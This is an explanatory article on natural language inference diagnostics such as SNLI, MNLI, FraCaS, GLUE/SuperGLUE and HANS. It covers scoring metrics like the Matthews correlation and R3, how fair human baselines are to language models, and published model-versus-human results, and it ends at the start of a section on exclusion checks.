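# Comparing language models and people on natural language inference diagnostics: how to make the human baseline fair

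## What is an NLI diagnostic, and what is its human score for?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The three possible labels are entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers use the task to test language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, because the answer depends almost entirely on what the two sentences mean. Many of these tests come with a human score, and readers tend to treat the gap between people and models as a measure of how well models understand language. How informative that gap is depends on the test and on why researchers collected the human score.

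The instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs, illustrate the three labels clearly. To build the corpus, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) showed photo captions to about 2,500 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The sample caption in the instructions was "Two dogs are running through a field."

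| Hypothesis | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| "There are animals outdoors." | entailment | entailment |
| "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | neutral | not entailment |
| "The pets are sitting on a couch." | contradiction | not entailment |

The last column gives the two-label form of the task, which merges neutral and contradiction. Some test sets come only in that form, and researchers often convert three-label sets to match them.

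Even simple labels depend on conventions. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event, and are neutral if they may describe different ones. SNLI avoids most of this ambiguity by tying both sentences to one photo. Labels also depend on how much background knowledge is allowed. The SNLI instructions told workers to use what they knew about the world, while other tests allow only what the premise states. "Anna lives in Paris" entails "Anna lives in France" under the first rule, but not under a strict reading of the second.

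### Ordinary test sets and diagnostic suites

SNLI and its successor MNLI are ordinary NLI test sets. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission report. Both projects took premises from existing text and had crowd workers write the hypotheses. Four more workers then labelled each test item. The gold label, the answer that counts as correct, is the one that got at least three of the five votes. The roughly 2% of items without such a majority are not scored.

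A score on a set like this measures how often a model is right about the kind of pair that crowd workers tend to write. It is a much weaker measure of which inferences the model can draw, because nobody controlled how often each kind of inference appears. Williams and colleagues judged that reasoning about time, belief and modality (words such as "should") was so rare in SNLI that it hardly affected performance. A model could get all of those items wrong and still score well.

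To build a diagnostic suite, researchers first list the kinds of inference they want to test and then write items for each. The prototype for this approach is FraCaS, named after a European project of the mid-1990s, A Framework for Computational Semantics. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) argued that the ability to draw inferences is part of understanding meaning, and so the best thing to test. They proposed giving a system a short text and asking whether a further claim follows from it. They also insisted on including claims that do not follow, because a test of only valid inferences would invite cheating.

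FraCaS has 346 problems under nine headings, the largest of which are quantifiers (words such as "every", "no" and "few") and temporal reference. Many items come in nearly identical pairs. "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature" implies that an Irishman won a Nobel prize, but if the premise and hypothesis are swapped, the right answer becomes "don't know". If the premise is "No delegate finished the report", the hypothesis that some delegate finished it on time is false.

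The original problems were questions, which MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, rewrote as hypotheses to make NLI items. The answer was "yes" for 52% of the problems, "don't know" for 27% and "no" for 9%. The other 12% had answers that fit none of these. In one, the question is whether there are tenors who will give their fees to charity, given that at most two will, and the official answer is "At most two". For such cases MacCartney had to judge which standard label to assign, if any. The gold labels were the answers of specialists in semantics, not the result of a vote by ordinary speakers.

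The next decade's tests, the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, went back to sampling. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) traces their origin to difficulties in machine translation, question answering and information extraction, and describes them as the dominant reasoning tasks for many years. The FraCaS approach returned in 2018 with *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks with a public leaderboard. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wrote a separate diagnostic set to accompany it, based roughly on the FraCaS list of phenomena.

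For each phenomenon, they looked for a real sentence in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers that they could easily turn into an example, and made small edits to get a pair of sentences with nearly the same words. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, which gave 1,100 items. Each item is tagged with the phenomena it shows, using 33 tags in four groups: lexical semantics (the meanings of words), predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom), logic, and knowledge.

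One item, tagged for quantifiers and double negation, has the premise "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the hypothesis "I have never seen a hummingbird". The label is neutral, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. When the sentences are swapped, the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one not flying.

A second item is tagged "lexical entailment" and "downward monotone". Its premise is that the timing of a meeting has not been set, and its hypothesis is that the timing has not been considered. Setting a time involves considering it, but negation reverses the direction of the inference, which is what makes the context downward monotone. The labels therefore again differ by direction, with neutral from premise to hypothesis and entailment from hypothesis to premise. A third item, tagged for universal quantifiers,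 has a premise expressing sympathy with "all those affected by this accident" and a hypothesis expressing sympathy with a single victim. The premise entails the hypothesis, but the reverse is neutral.

In all three, the two sentences share most of their words in either order, so counting shared words helps little. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hypothesis alone gives away the label, by training two simple classifiers on SNLI and MNLI using only the hypotheses. Their accuracy on the diagnostic was 32.7% and 36.4%, about the same as guessing among three labels.

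Wang and colleagues offered the set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool". They had picked the items by hand, and NLI has no natural population of sentence pairs to sample from, so they did not expect a score on the diagnostic to reflect general performance. They advised comparing different models on the same category rather than one model across categories. One reason is that contradictions make up 14% of the items on predicate-argument structure but 32% of those on knowledge. The categories may also differ in difficulty in other ways.

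The warning applies to a human average too. Suppose people and a model score equally well on every phenomenon except double negation, where people lead by 30 points. The overall gap is 3 points if double negation makes up a tenth of the items and 15 points if it makes up half. The gap changes only because the test-makers chose a different mix of items.

Researchers soon moved towards the use that the warning had discouraged. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), GLUE's successor, kept the diagnostic in two-label form and reported a single human score for it in the same table as the models' scores. Later suites have tried to preserve the detail about individual phenomena. In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) brought together datasets for 36 phenomena and treated each phenomenon as a separate task, arguing that the usual benchmarks had come to serve more to rank models than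 to explain what they can do.

### Accuracy, Matthews correlation and R3

Accuracy is the share of items on which the answer matches the gold label. It is easy to interpret, but it rewards guessing when one label is more common than the others. The GLUE diagnostic is 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. If neutral and contradiction are merged into "not entailment", giving that answer every time yields 58% accuracy.

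The Matthews correlation corrects for this. Let TP be the number of entailed items that somebody labels as entailed, TN the number of non-entailed items labelled as non-entailed, FP the non-entailed items wrongly labelled as entailed, and FN the entailed items wrongly labelled as non-entailed. Then

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

If someone answers 44 of 50 entailed items and 44 of 50 non-entailed items correctly, their accuracy is 88%. The numerator is 44 × 44 − 6 × 6 = 1,900 and the denominator is 2,500, so the correlation is 0.76. Someone who answers "entailment" every time has an accuracy of 50%. TN and FN are then both zero, so the numerator and denominator are also zero, and by convention the correlation counts as 0. A correlation of 1 means that every answer is right, and −1 means that every answer is wrong.

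When the labels are uneven, accuracy and the correlation can differ widely. If 90 of 100 items are entailed, and someone gets 86 of those right but only 2 of the other 10, their accuracy is 88% but the correlation is only 0.20. Researchers have not agreed on one best measure for two-label tasks, as Chicco and Jurman (2020) note in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, though they favour the MCC.

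For three labels GLUE uses R3, a generalisation of the same idea. Let s be the number of items and c the number of right answers. For each label, let t be the number of items that have it as their gold label and p the number of times somebody chose it. Then

R3 = (c × s − Σ p × t) / √[(s² − Σ p²)(s² − Σ t²)]

where each sum runs over the three labels. With only two labels the formula gives exactly the Matthews correlation. Anyone who gives the same answer throughout again scores 0, and a perfect score is again 1. The bottom of the scale is different: somebody who spreads the three answers evenly over a balanced set and gets every item wrong scores −0.5, not −1.

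A three-label score and a two-label score on the same items therefore measure different things. For example, on 100 items with the GLUE diagnostic's label mix, a person whose only mistake is labelling 12 contradictions neutral would have 88% accuracy and an R3 of 0.83 on three labels. If neutral and contradiction are merged, the same answers have 100% accuracy and a correlation of 1. So a human score from GLUE cannot be the baseline for a model's result on SuperGLUE's version of the set, or vice versa.

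### Four uses of a human score

People collect human scores for at least four purposes, and a baseline that suits one can mislead in another.

The most modest purpose of a human score is to check that the items have answers a person can find. Test-makers mislabel items and write ambiguous ones, and a human trial reveals these. In *Testing the FraCaS test suite*, Cooper, Chatzikyriakidis and Dobnik gave 15 FraCaS problems to 14 master's students who had just heard a lecture on inference, and to 46 university employees and friends who had no introduction to the task. A small group is enough for this kind of check, and training does no harm, because the aim is to learn whether careful people arrive at the gold label. The useful result is the list of items on which capable people reject that label, and the average score matters little.

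A human score can also be a target, the level at which a system would be good enough. GLUE's human score was used this way. After models passed it in 2019, researchers saw little room left for progress on the benchmark and built a harder one. A target makes sense only relative to a particular group of people. If a model is meant to take over work that trained annotators do, the baseline should come from trained annotators under their normal working conditions, not from untrained crowd workers.

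Treating the human score as a ceiling is a stronger claim than treating it as a target, because it assumes that nobody could do better and that whatever people miss is a fault in the items. Williams and colleagues reasoned this way about SNLI. The best model had come within a few points of human accuracy, so they saw little room left for telling strong models apart. But a typical crowd worker's score is a poor estimate of the ceiling, since some of the errors are lapses of attention that a model need not make. A better estimate requires the best performance people can produce, which means giving experts enough time, combining several answers into one, and checking the gold labels. If a model scores above the supposed ceiling, the estimate was usually too low.

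The last use, and the one most readers have in mind, is to find out whether a model handles inference as people do. Human mistakes are part of the evidence here. The baseline has to keep individual answers, because a majority vote over five people doesn't show how any one of them reasoned. It also needs enough people on each item to show which items they find hard, and instructions that match what the model received. A single average is of little use because, as Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) point out in *Beyond Leaderboards*, it doesn't reveal whether a model draws the inference or picks up a surface cue that happens to go with the right label.

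When Wang and colleagues assembled the main SuperGLUE tasks, they dropped candidates that were too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for their baseline models. They kept the diagnostic because top models still did badly on it. Selecting tests this way is sensible for building a target that will last a few years, but it favors people in a comparison of reasoning ability, because part of the gap between people and models comes from the selection.

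## What human scores have been published, and how have models done against them?

In 2018 and 2019, three teams with overlapping members around New York University collected the best-known human scores on English NLI tests. Two of the teams each used about 100 items from the GLUE diagnostic. The third covered all nine GLUE tasks, with up to 500 items per task. Researchers still compare newer models with these scores.

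### Six researchers on the GLUE diagnostic

Wang and colleagues drew 50 sentence pairs at random from the GLUE diagnostic and had six natural language processing researchers label each pair in both directions, making 100 items. The researchers' average R3 was 0.80. Wang and colleagues did not combine the answers into a vote, so 0.80 is the score of a typical member of the group.

An R3 of 0.80 is hard to picture, but it converts roughly into an accuracy. Suppose somebody uses each label about as often as it occurs among the gold labels. The formula for R3 then shrinks to

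R3 = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the person's accuracy and e is the accuracy of random guessing at those rates, which is the sum of the squared label shares. On the GLUE diagnostic e is 0.42² + 0.35² + 0.23² = 0.35, so an R3 of 0.80 means an accuracy of about 87%.

The six researchers' Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73. By the same conversion, pairs of them chose the same label on about 82% of the items. If people who are right 87% of the time made their mistakes on unrelated items, two of them would agree only about 77% of the time, so the researchers tended to miss the same items. Either those items were hard for everyone or their gold labels were doubtful, but we can't tell which from an average score.

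The best model Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 had an R3 of 0.28, which they reported as 28 because they multiplied model scores by 100. Its scores varied by phenomenon, with 85 on universal quantifiers and −26 on restrictivity (whether a modifier narrows down the noun it belongs to). They looked at the quantifier items and concluded that a cue such as the word "all" was often enough to get them right.

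The researchers' 80 is an average over all phenomena, so it is not a fair baseline for that 85. Wang and colleagues gave no human score for quantifiers or any other category. With 100 items and 33 tags, most categories would have had too few items to support one.

### Crowd workers on all of GLUE

For GLUE's main tasks, the human figures available before 2019 came from many different procedures. The makers of the Recognizing Textual Entailment sets, for instance, had reported agreement between annotators that ranged from 80% to 97% depending on the year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, used one procedure for all nine tasks:

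1. Workers on Hybrid, a crowdsourcing platform, read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, five to a page. A button on each page revealed the right answers.
2. Workers who got fewer than 65% of the examples right could not continue.
3. Nangia and Bowman drew 500 test items at random for each task and collected answers to each item from five different workers. One task, WNLI, had only 147 test items, and they used 145 of them.
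4. The majority label counted as the human answer. On about 2% of MNLI items two labels tied, and Nangia and Bowman took the one that was more common in the development set, a portion of the data kept for tuning models.
5. GLUE's organisers scored the answers against the hidden gold labels.

The 65% threshold was low on purpose. Workers could change their practice answers after pressing the button, so the threshold could screen out people who made little effort, but hardly those who lacked ability. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 an hour for the real task.

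Four of the nine tasks are forms of NLI. MNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres. RTE combines several Recognizing Textual Entailment datasets. In QNLI the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in WNLI whether a pronoun refers to a particular person or thing. The table gives accuracy on these tasks for the workers, for BERT (a widely used language model from Google) and for BigBird, a version of BERT trained on several tasks at once. "Unanimous" means the items on which all five workers agreed.

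| Task | People | BERT | BigBird | People, unanimous | BERT, unanimous | BERT, 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 92.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 61.8 |
| MNLI mismatched | 92.8 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 63.0 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 | 61.5 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 | 65.1 |
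| All nine GLUE tasks | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 93.7 | 83.5 | 68.5 |

(BigBird's QNLI score is for a slightly revised test set.)

People led on six of the nine tasks. They trailed on QNLI and two paraphrase tasks. They trailed most on Quora Question Pairs, which tests spotting duplicate questions. BERT's accuracy on it was 89.3% and the workers' was 80.4%.

Nangia and Bowman blamed the instructions, because they did not have the guidelines behind the Quora labels and could not infer simple rules from the data. In their sample, questions about preparing for a job interview and for a *first* job interview are labelled as duplicates, while questions about charging power banks of different capacities are not. BERT had 364,000 labelled examples from which to learn such patterns, compared with 20 for the workers.

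To test this explanation, they rescored people and BERT on the unanimous items only. They reasoned that this would remove items the instructions didn't clearly cover, along with items that are hard in themselves. Unclear instructions hurt only the workers, because BERT learns the labels from examples. A wider gap on the remaining items would therefore mean that the instructions had lowered the human score. The overall gap widened from 6.6 points to 10.2, and people moved ahead of BERT on QNLI and on one of the paraphrase tasks.

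However, the test favors people, because choosing unanimous items pushes the human score towards 100% by construction, while BERT's score rises only if those items are also easier for BERT. For example, if five workers each get a random tenth of two-label items wrong, they will all agree on about 59% of the items and be wrong on almost none of those. The unanimous items were easier for BERT on MNLI matched, where the gap shrank from 5.3 points to 2.1. On RTE they mostly were not, and the gap stayed at about 24 points. The RTE result is more informative, because BERT got many items wrong there that five people found clear.

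Nangia and Bowman also retrained BERT on fewer examples, to bring its training closer to what the workers had received. Its MNLI matched accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.4% with 5,000 examples, 66.5% with 1,000, and 61.8% with 500. The last score is 30 points below that of people who had seen 20 examples. They concluded that neural models were still seriously weak at learning such tasks from little data.

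WNLI, with 634 training examples, followed the same pattern. No system on the leaderboard had beaten always giving the most common answer, and several teams had suggested that the task was broken. The workers scored 95.9%, which ruled that out, at least for the test items. Within months, other researchers got a model to 90.4% by generating extra training data.

### How much difference experts make

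Nangia and Bowman called their baseline conservative, meaning that better-prepared people would do better. Their evidence came from CoLA, a GLUE task about whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The crowd's majority vote had a Matthews correlation of 66.4 (scaled by 100), compared with 71.3 for the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students whom CoLA's creators had tested on 200 sentences.

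The choice of group decides how close the models were. BigBird's 65.4 is one point below the crowd and almost six below the linguists.

The linguists may have scored higher partly because they knew the conventions behind the gold labels. CoLA's sentences and labels come from books and articles on linguistic theory. The crowd workers had to judge whether the speaker of a sentence was a native speaker of English, which is slightly different from judging whether the sentence is acceptable.

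A later study in Chinese supports the same conclusion. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) built *OCNLI*, a Chinese counterpart to MNLI with about 56,000 pairs, and followed Nangia and Bowman's procedure to get a human score. Five undergraduates who had not worked on the project read the instructions, labelled 20 training examples and then saw the answers with explanations. They then labelled 300 test items, and their majority label matched the gold label on 90.3% of them.

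Hu and colleagues then repeated the test with five linguistics PhDs who knew NLI from their own research. This group scored 89.3%, with three fewer items correct than the undergraduates, but its members agreed with each other more often. All five linguists gave the same answer on 61% of the items, compared with 55% for the undergraduates. The gold labels were majority votes by students of Chinese and other languages. Expertise in linguistics seems to help most when linguists' conventions determine the right answer.

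Hu and colleagues used the undergraduates' score as their baseline because they thought the linguists' familiarity with the task might bias theirs. The best Chinese model, a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), scored 78.2%, 12 points below the undergraduates. The English RoBERTa was only about 2 points below people on MNLI, and T5 had already roughly matched people there, with scores of 92.1% and 91.9%. The human scores were collected in nearly the same way, so the two gaps are easier to compare than most. However, the English models had about 393,000 training examples and the Chinese ones about 50,000, so the wider Chinese gap may be partly due to the smaller training set.

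### The same diagnostic with two labels

In late May 2019, the best system on GLUE scored 83.9, below the human workers' 87.1. By early July, another system had reached 88.4. Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE in response and collected a new human score for its two-label version of the diagnostic.

They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing platform. The diagnostic has no training data, so the workers practised on up to 30 examples from RTE and checked their answers as they went. To continue, a worker had to label at least five examples and score at or above the median for everyone in training. A median cutoff can exclude nearly half the workers however good they are, so it is a much stronger filter than Nangia and Bowman's 65% cutoff. Five workers then labelled each of 100 random diagnostic items. Their majority vote had an accuracy of 88% and a Matthews correlation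 of 0.77.

The instructions included three worked examples of entailment. In one, the statement that a woman "does not disagree" with her brother's opinion entails that she agrees with it. This is double negation, which the diagnostic tests, so the workers had a small hint about a kind of inference on which many early models had done poorly.

The two teams measured different things, so their scores of 0.80 and 0.77 do not show that researchers do slightly better than crowd workers.

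| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| People | six language-technology researchers | crowd workers at or above the median in training |
| Items | 100 (50 pairs in both directions) | 100 |
| Labels | three | two |
| Pooling | average of individual scores | majority vote of five |
| Measure | R3 | Matthews correlation |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | about 87% (estimated above) | 88% |

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label removes only the mistakes between those two. A researcher who gets 13 of 100 items wrong on three labels could therefore have a two-label correlation anywhere from about 0.73, if every mistake involves entailment, to 1, if none does. The workers' correlation of 0.77 falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the published numbers which group was better at the task. The workers' score also comes from a vote, which is usually more accurate than the average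 voter.

SuperGLUE has a second, smaller diagnostic, Winogender, which tests for gender bias. Its items come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. For example, one item might have the premise "The engineer told the client that she needed more time" and the hypothesis "The engineer needed more time", and its twin would have "he" in place of "she". Wang and colleagues report accuracy and a gender parity score, the percentage of pairs whose two items get the same answer. People had an accuracy of 99.7% and a parity score of 99.3%.

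According to the appendix, the human scores are based on 100 random items per task, except for one task that workers labelled in full. That can't be right for Winogender, because majority votes on 100 items would give whole percentages, and the published figures aren't whole. Either the sample was larger than 100 or the scoring differed from the description. A single mistake among 300 items, or 150 pairs, would produce both figures.

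Wang and colleagues warned that all their human scores depend on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. On PAWS, a paraphrase test they considered for SuperGLUE but left out, people scored 84% under the same procedure, and BERT scored 91.9%.

### Model scores on the diagnostic, 2018 to 2023

The labels on this diagnostic changed in 2019, so model scores from before and after the change form two separate series. The later scores in the table come from the SuperGLUE leaderboard, as reproduced in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023). All scores are multiplied by 100.

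| Model | Labels | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best starting model for GLUE, 2018 | three | 28 | 80 |
| Best on the GLUE leaderboard, mid-2019 | three | 42 | 80 |
| BERT, 2019 | two | 23 | 77 |
| BERT with extra training on MNLI, 2019 | two | 38 | 77 |
| Turing NLR v5 | two | 67.8 | 76.6 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | two | 68.6 | 76.6 |
| ST-MoE-32B | two | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| PaLM 540B | two | 72.9 | 76.6 |
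| Vega v2 | two | −0.4 | 76.6 |

A rise "from 42 to 73" would mix the two scales. The two-label scores rose from 38 to 73, with people at 77.

The training data changed along with the labels. Teams on the GLUE leaderboard had to use the model they had trained on MNLI's 393,000 examples. SuperGLUE does not include MNLI, so Wang and colleagues asked for answers from the model trained on RTE, which has 2,500. In the two BERT rows, extra training on MNLI raised the same underlying model's score by 15 points. A model can therefore score low on the diagnostic because it had too little training on the task, and not only because it handles the phenomena badly.

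In 2019, model performance also varied by linguistic phenomenon. Models had improved on double negation but still did poorly on restrictivity. Some systems did worse than chance on disjunction and on downward monotone contexts such as negation.

By 2023 the best systems had passed people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests, and people ranked eighth overall. People still led on some tests, including the diagnostic, where PaLM's correlation of 0.729 was 3.7 points below theirs. If PaLM used the two labels about as often as they occur, its correlation corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%, compared with 88% for people. Declerck and colleagues object that on almost every SuperGLUE task people answered a small sample while the models answered the full test set. On the diagnostic, people answered 100 of the 1,104 items, so their lead amounts to one or two items in that sample.

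### How the top-ranked model scored −0.4

Vega v2 led the overall leaderboard and scored 96.0 on RTE, above the human score of 93.6. It scored −0.4 on the diagnostic, no better than guessing, and had a perfect gender parity score of 100 on Winogender.

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, give enough detail to work out what happened on the diagnostic. They put Vega v2's accuracy at 43.3%, which is worse than the 58.3% available to anyone who always answers "not entailment". They also report its F1 score for each label, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. Only one set of counts fits all these numbers:

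| | Vega v2 answers "entailment" | Vega v2 answers "not entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| 460 entailed items | 411 | 49 |
| 644 non-entailed items | 577 | 67 |

Vega v2 answered "entailment" for 89% of the entailed items and 90% of the others, so its answers carried almost no information about the gold label. Its Matthews correlation was (411 × 67 − 577 × 49) / 184,000 ≈ −736 / 184,000 ≈ −0.004, or −0.4 when multiplied by 100.

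The perfect parity score has a similar explanation. A model that gives the same answer to every Winogender item gives the same answer to both members of each pair, so its parity score is 100. Its accuracy is 50% if half the items are entailed. Wang and colleagues therefore insisted that a high parity score means nothing without high accuracy. In their 2019 results, BERT had a parity score of 97.8 and an accuracy of 51.7%. The comparison by Declerck and colleagues lists Vega v2's parity score without its accuracy, so a score that may come from giving the same answer every time appears in bold as the best in its column.

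A model that gets 96% on RTE should do far better than chance on a similar task. The most likely explanation is that the team never seriously ran Vega v2 on the diagnostics. Neither diagnostic counts towards the SuperGLUE average, so submitting filler answers doesn't lower a team's average. In 2019 a simple baseline that averages the word vectors in each sentence got the same scores as Vega v2, −0.4 on the diagnostic and 100 on parity, with 50% accuracy. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the team had submitted that baseline's answers. Vega v2's score is therefore poor evidence of profound limits in semantic understanding, although Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez include it among the diagnostic results they treat as a sign of such limits.

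### Newer models, old human scores

Interest in NLI tests faded as large language models spread. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that of the papers announcing major models, only the one for GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) reported an NLI score. To see whether the tests were still useful, they ran six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on five NLI tests, including MNLI, SNLI, HANS and ANLI.

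HANS and ANLI both target known weaknesses in models. HANS has 30,000 items generated from templates so that counting shared words gives the wrong answer. Its human scores come from a separate study. For ANLI, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fool a particular model, and when they succeeded, other people checked the label. There were three rounds, each against a stronger model than the last.

That procedure makes ANLI awkward for comparing models with people. The dataset includes an item only if a model got it wrong and human checkers accepted the label, which builds in a gap between people and those particular models. Later models were not used to select items, though they may share some of the same weaknesses.

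Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) note in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* that GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI in 2020. For their own study, a linguist with a decade of experience in NLI tagged the kinds of reasoning behind the label of each of the 3,200 development items. The linguist disagreed with the gold label on 3.3% of the items in the first round, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third. The linguist was explaining existing labels, and someone who has to find the answer will miss more, so these figures don't translate into a human accuracy of 97%.

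Some labels also become outdated. One item concerns a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis is that the film is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The gold label, entailment, was reasonable in 2019, but a person or model answering today would have good reason to reject it.

Madaan and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on every test except one of a different type, where the task is to pick the more plausible of two explanations. Adding one example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. The best models then reached 80% to 90% on some tests, but no model got above 70% on the third round of ANLI.

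The effect of the examples matters for Nangia and Bowman's conclusion about learning from little data. In 2019, BERT needed hundreds of thousands of examples to approach the scores of people who had seen 20. Five years later, models needed about as few examples as the workers had seen. Both models and workers may use the examples largely to learn what the labels mean and how to tell neutral from contradiction.

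Madaan and colleagues also looked for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. They found almost no sign that it had raised the scores of two models they trained themselves. They reviewed 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MNLI and found all of them at least somewhat open to interpretation.

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez ran several small open models on all 1,104 items of the GLUE diagnostic, using two labels. Phi3:medium had the highest reported accuracy, 76.8%, and llama3.2 reached 60.0%. They then added hints about how the words in the two sentences are related, for example that a dog is a kind of animal, and combined the models' answers with a decision tree, which raised the scores to 77.9% and 63.5%.

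The 76.8% accuracy of phi3:medium corresponds to a Matthews correlation of about 0.59, again worked out from the F1 scores. That is well below PaLM's 0.73 and the human 0.77. In 231 of its 256 errors, the model wrongly labeled the item as entailed.

These are small models from 2024, and Madaan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so neither set of results indicates how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Neither team collected new human answers. The human score for the two-label diagnostic still comes from the majority vote of Mechanical Turk workers on 100 items in 2019.

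## Who should the humans be, and whom may one exclude?

On the template-based HANS test, crowd workers scored 76% and linguists scored 97%. A model that scores 85% is therefore better than the crowd workers but worse than the linguists. The 76% also depends on an exclusion rule that left out more than half of the crowd workers who took the test.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models were getting NLI items right by using shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the label without the inference. They then gave some of the items to people to check that the test was not too hard.

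### The three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned three heuristics. Each is a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns show BERT's accuracy on items where the heuristic gives the right answer (entailed items) and where it gives the wrong one.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Item on which it fails | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed |
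|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

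The heuristics usually work on ordinary test sets. In MNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples where lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut.

For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any order, so that world knowledge would not help. They used only two labels because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but does not rule it out.

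BERT scored 84% on MNLI but averaged 55% over the six groups of HANS items, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%. Three older models did about as badly. BERT got every item wrong when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". It got about half the items right when they tested clauses that follow "if" or "unless".

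BERT's errors came largely from its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples from the same templates to MNLI, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups. But some of what it learned was narrow. When the added examples left out entailed passives ("The authors were supported by the tourists", so the tourists supported the authors), its accuracy on those items fell from 100% to 0%.

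### How crowd workers and linguists did

For the human study, McCoy and colleagues divided the templates into 114 categories, one for each variant and key word, so "believed" and "thought" counted separately. They took 20 items from each category and asked for five people's answers to each item on Mechanical Turk. Every participant labelled 57 items and 10 controls for $2. In five controls the hypothesis repeated the premise, and in the other five it added a "not".

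Controls like these are attention checks, easy items with known answers used to identify participants who aren't trying. One wrong answer was enough to exclude a participant, and 105 of the 200 failed. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy and spent an average of 8.9 seconds on each item, compared with 4.2 seconds for those who failed. The exclusions left about 2.4 answers per item instead of the planned five.

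The linguists were two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher who had not heard of the project. Each labelled one item from every category, plus 10 controls. Their average of 97% amounts to about ten mistakes in 342 answers.

McCoy and colleagues compared the crowd's 76% on HANS with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had reported for MNLI, and concluded that HANS is harder for people. It may well be harder, but the difference exaggerates by how much. Nangia and Bowman's figure comes from majority votes by workers who had practised first. The HANS participants answered individually and earned less than half as much, about $6.80 an hour based on an average session of 17.6 minutes. Because the fee was fixed, those who rushed earned more per hour.

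The pattern of the participants' mistakes is more informative than their average accuracy. They got 75% of the entailed items right and 77% of the others. Somebody who relied on the heuristics would have done very well on the entailed items and very badly on the rest, as BERT did. The ten controls could not have caught such a person, who could have passed them all by answering "entailment" unless the hypothesis contained "not". But the similar accuracy on both kinds of item shows that few participants can have relied on the heuristics.

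Random guessing also produces balanced errors, but it probably doesn't explain the 76%. If participants knew the answers as well as the linguists did but guessed on some items, they would have to guess on about 45% of them to score 76%. They would then get 22% of the controls wrong, and only about 8% of them would pass all ten, but 95 of the 200 participants did. Most of those 95 were probably reading the items, but either not closely enough for sentences like these or with a looser idea of what "follows from" means.

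### How strict should a check be?

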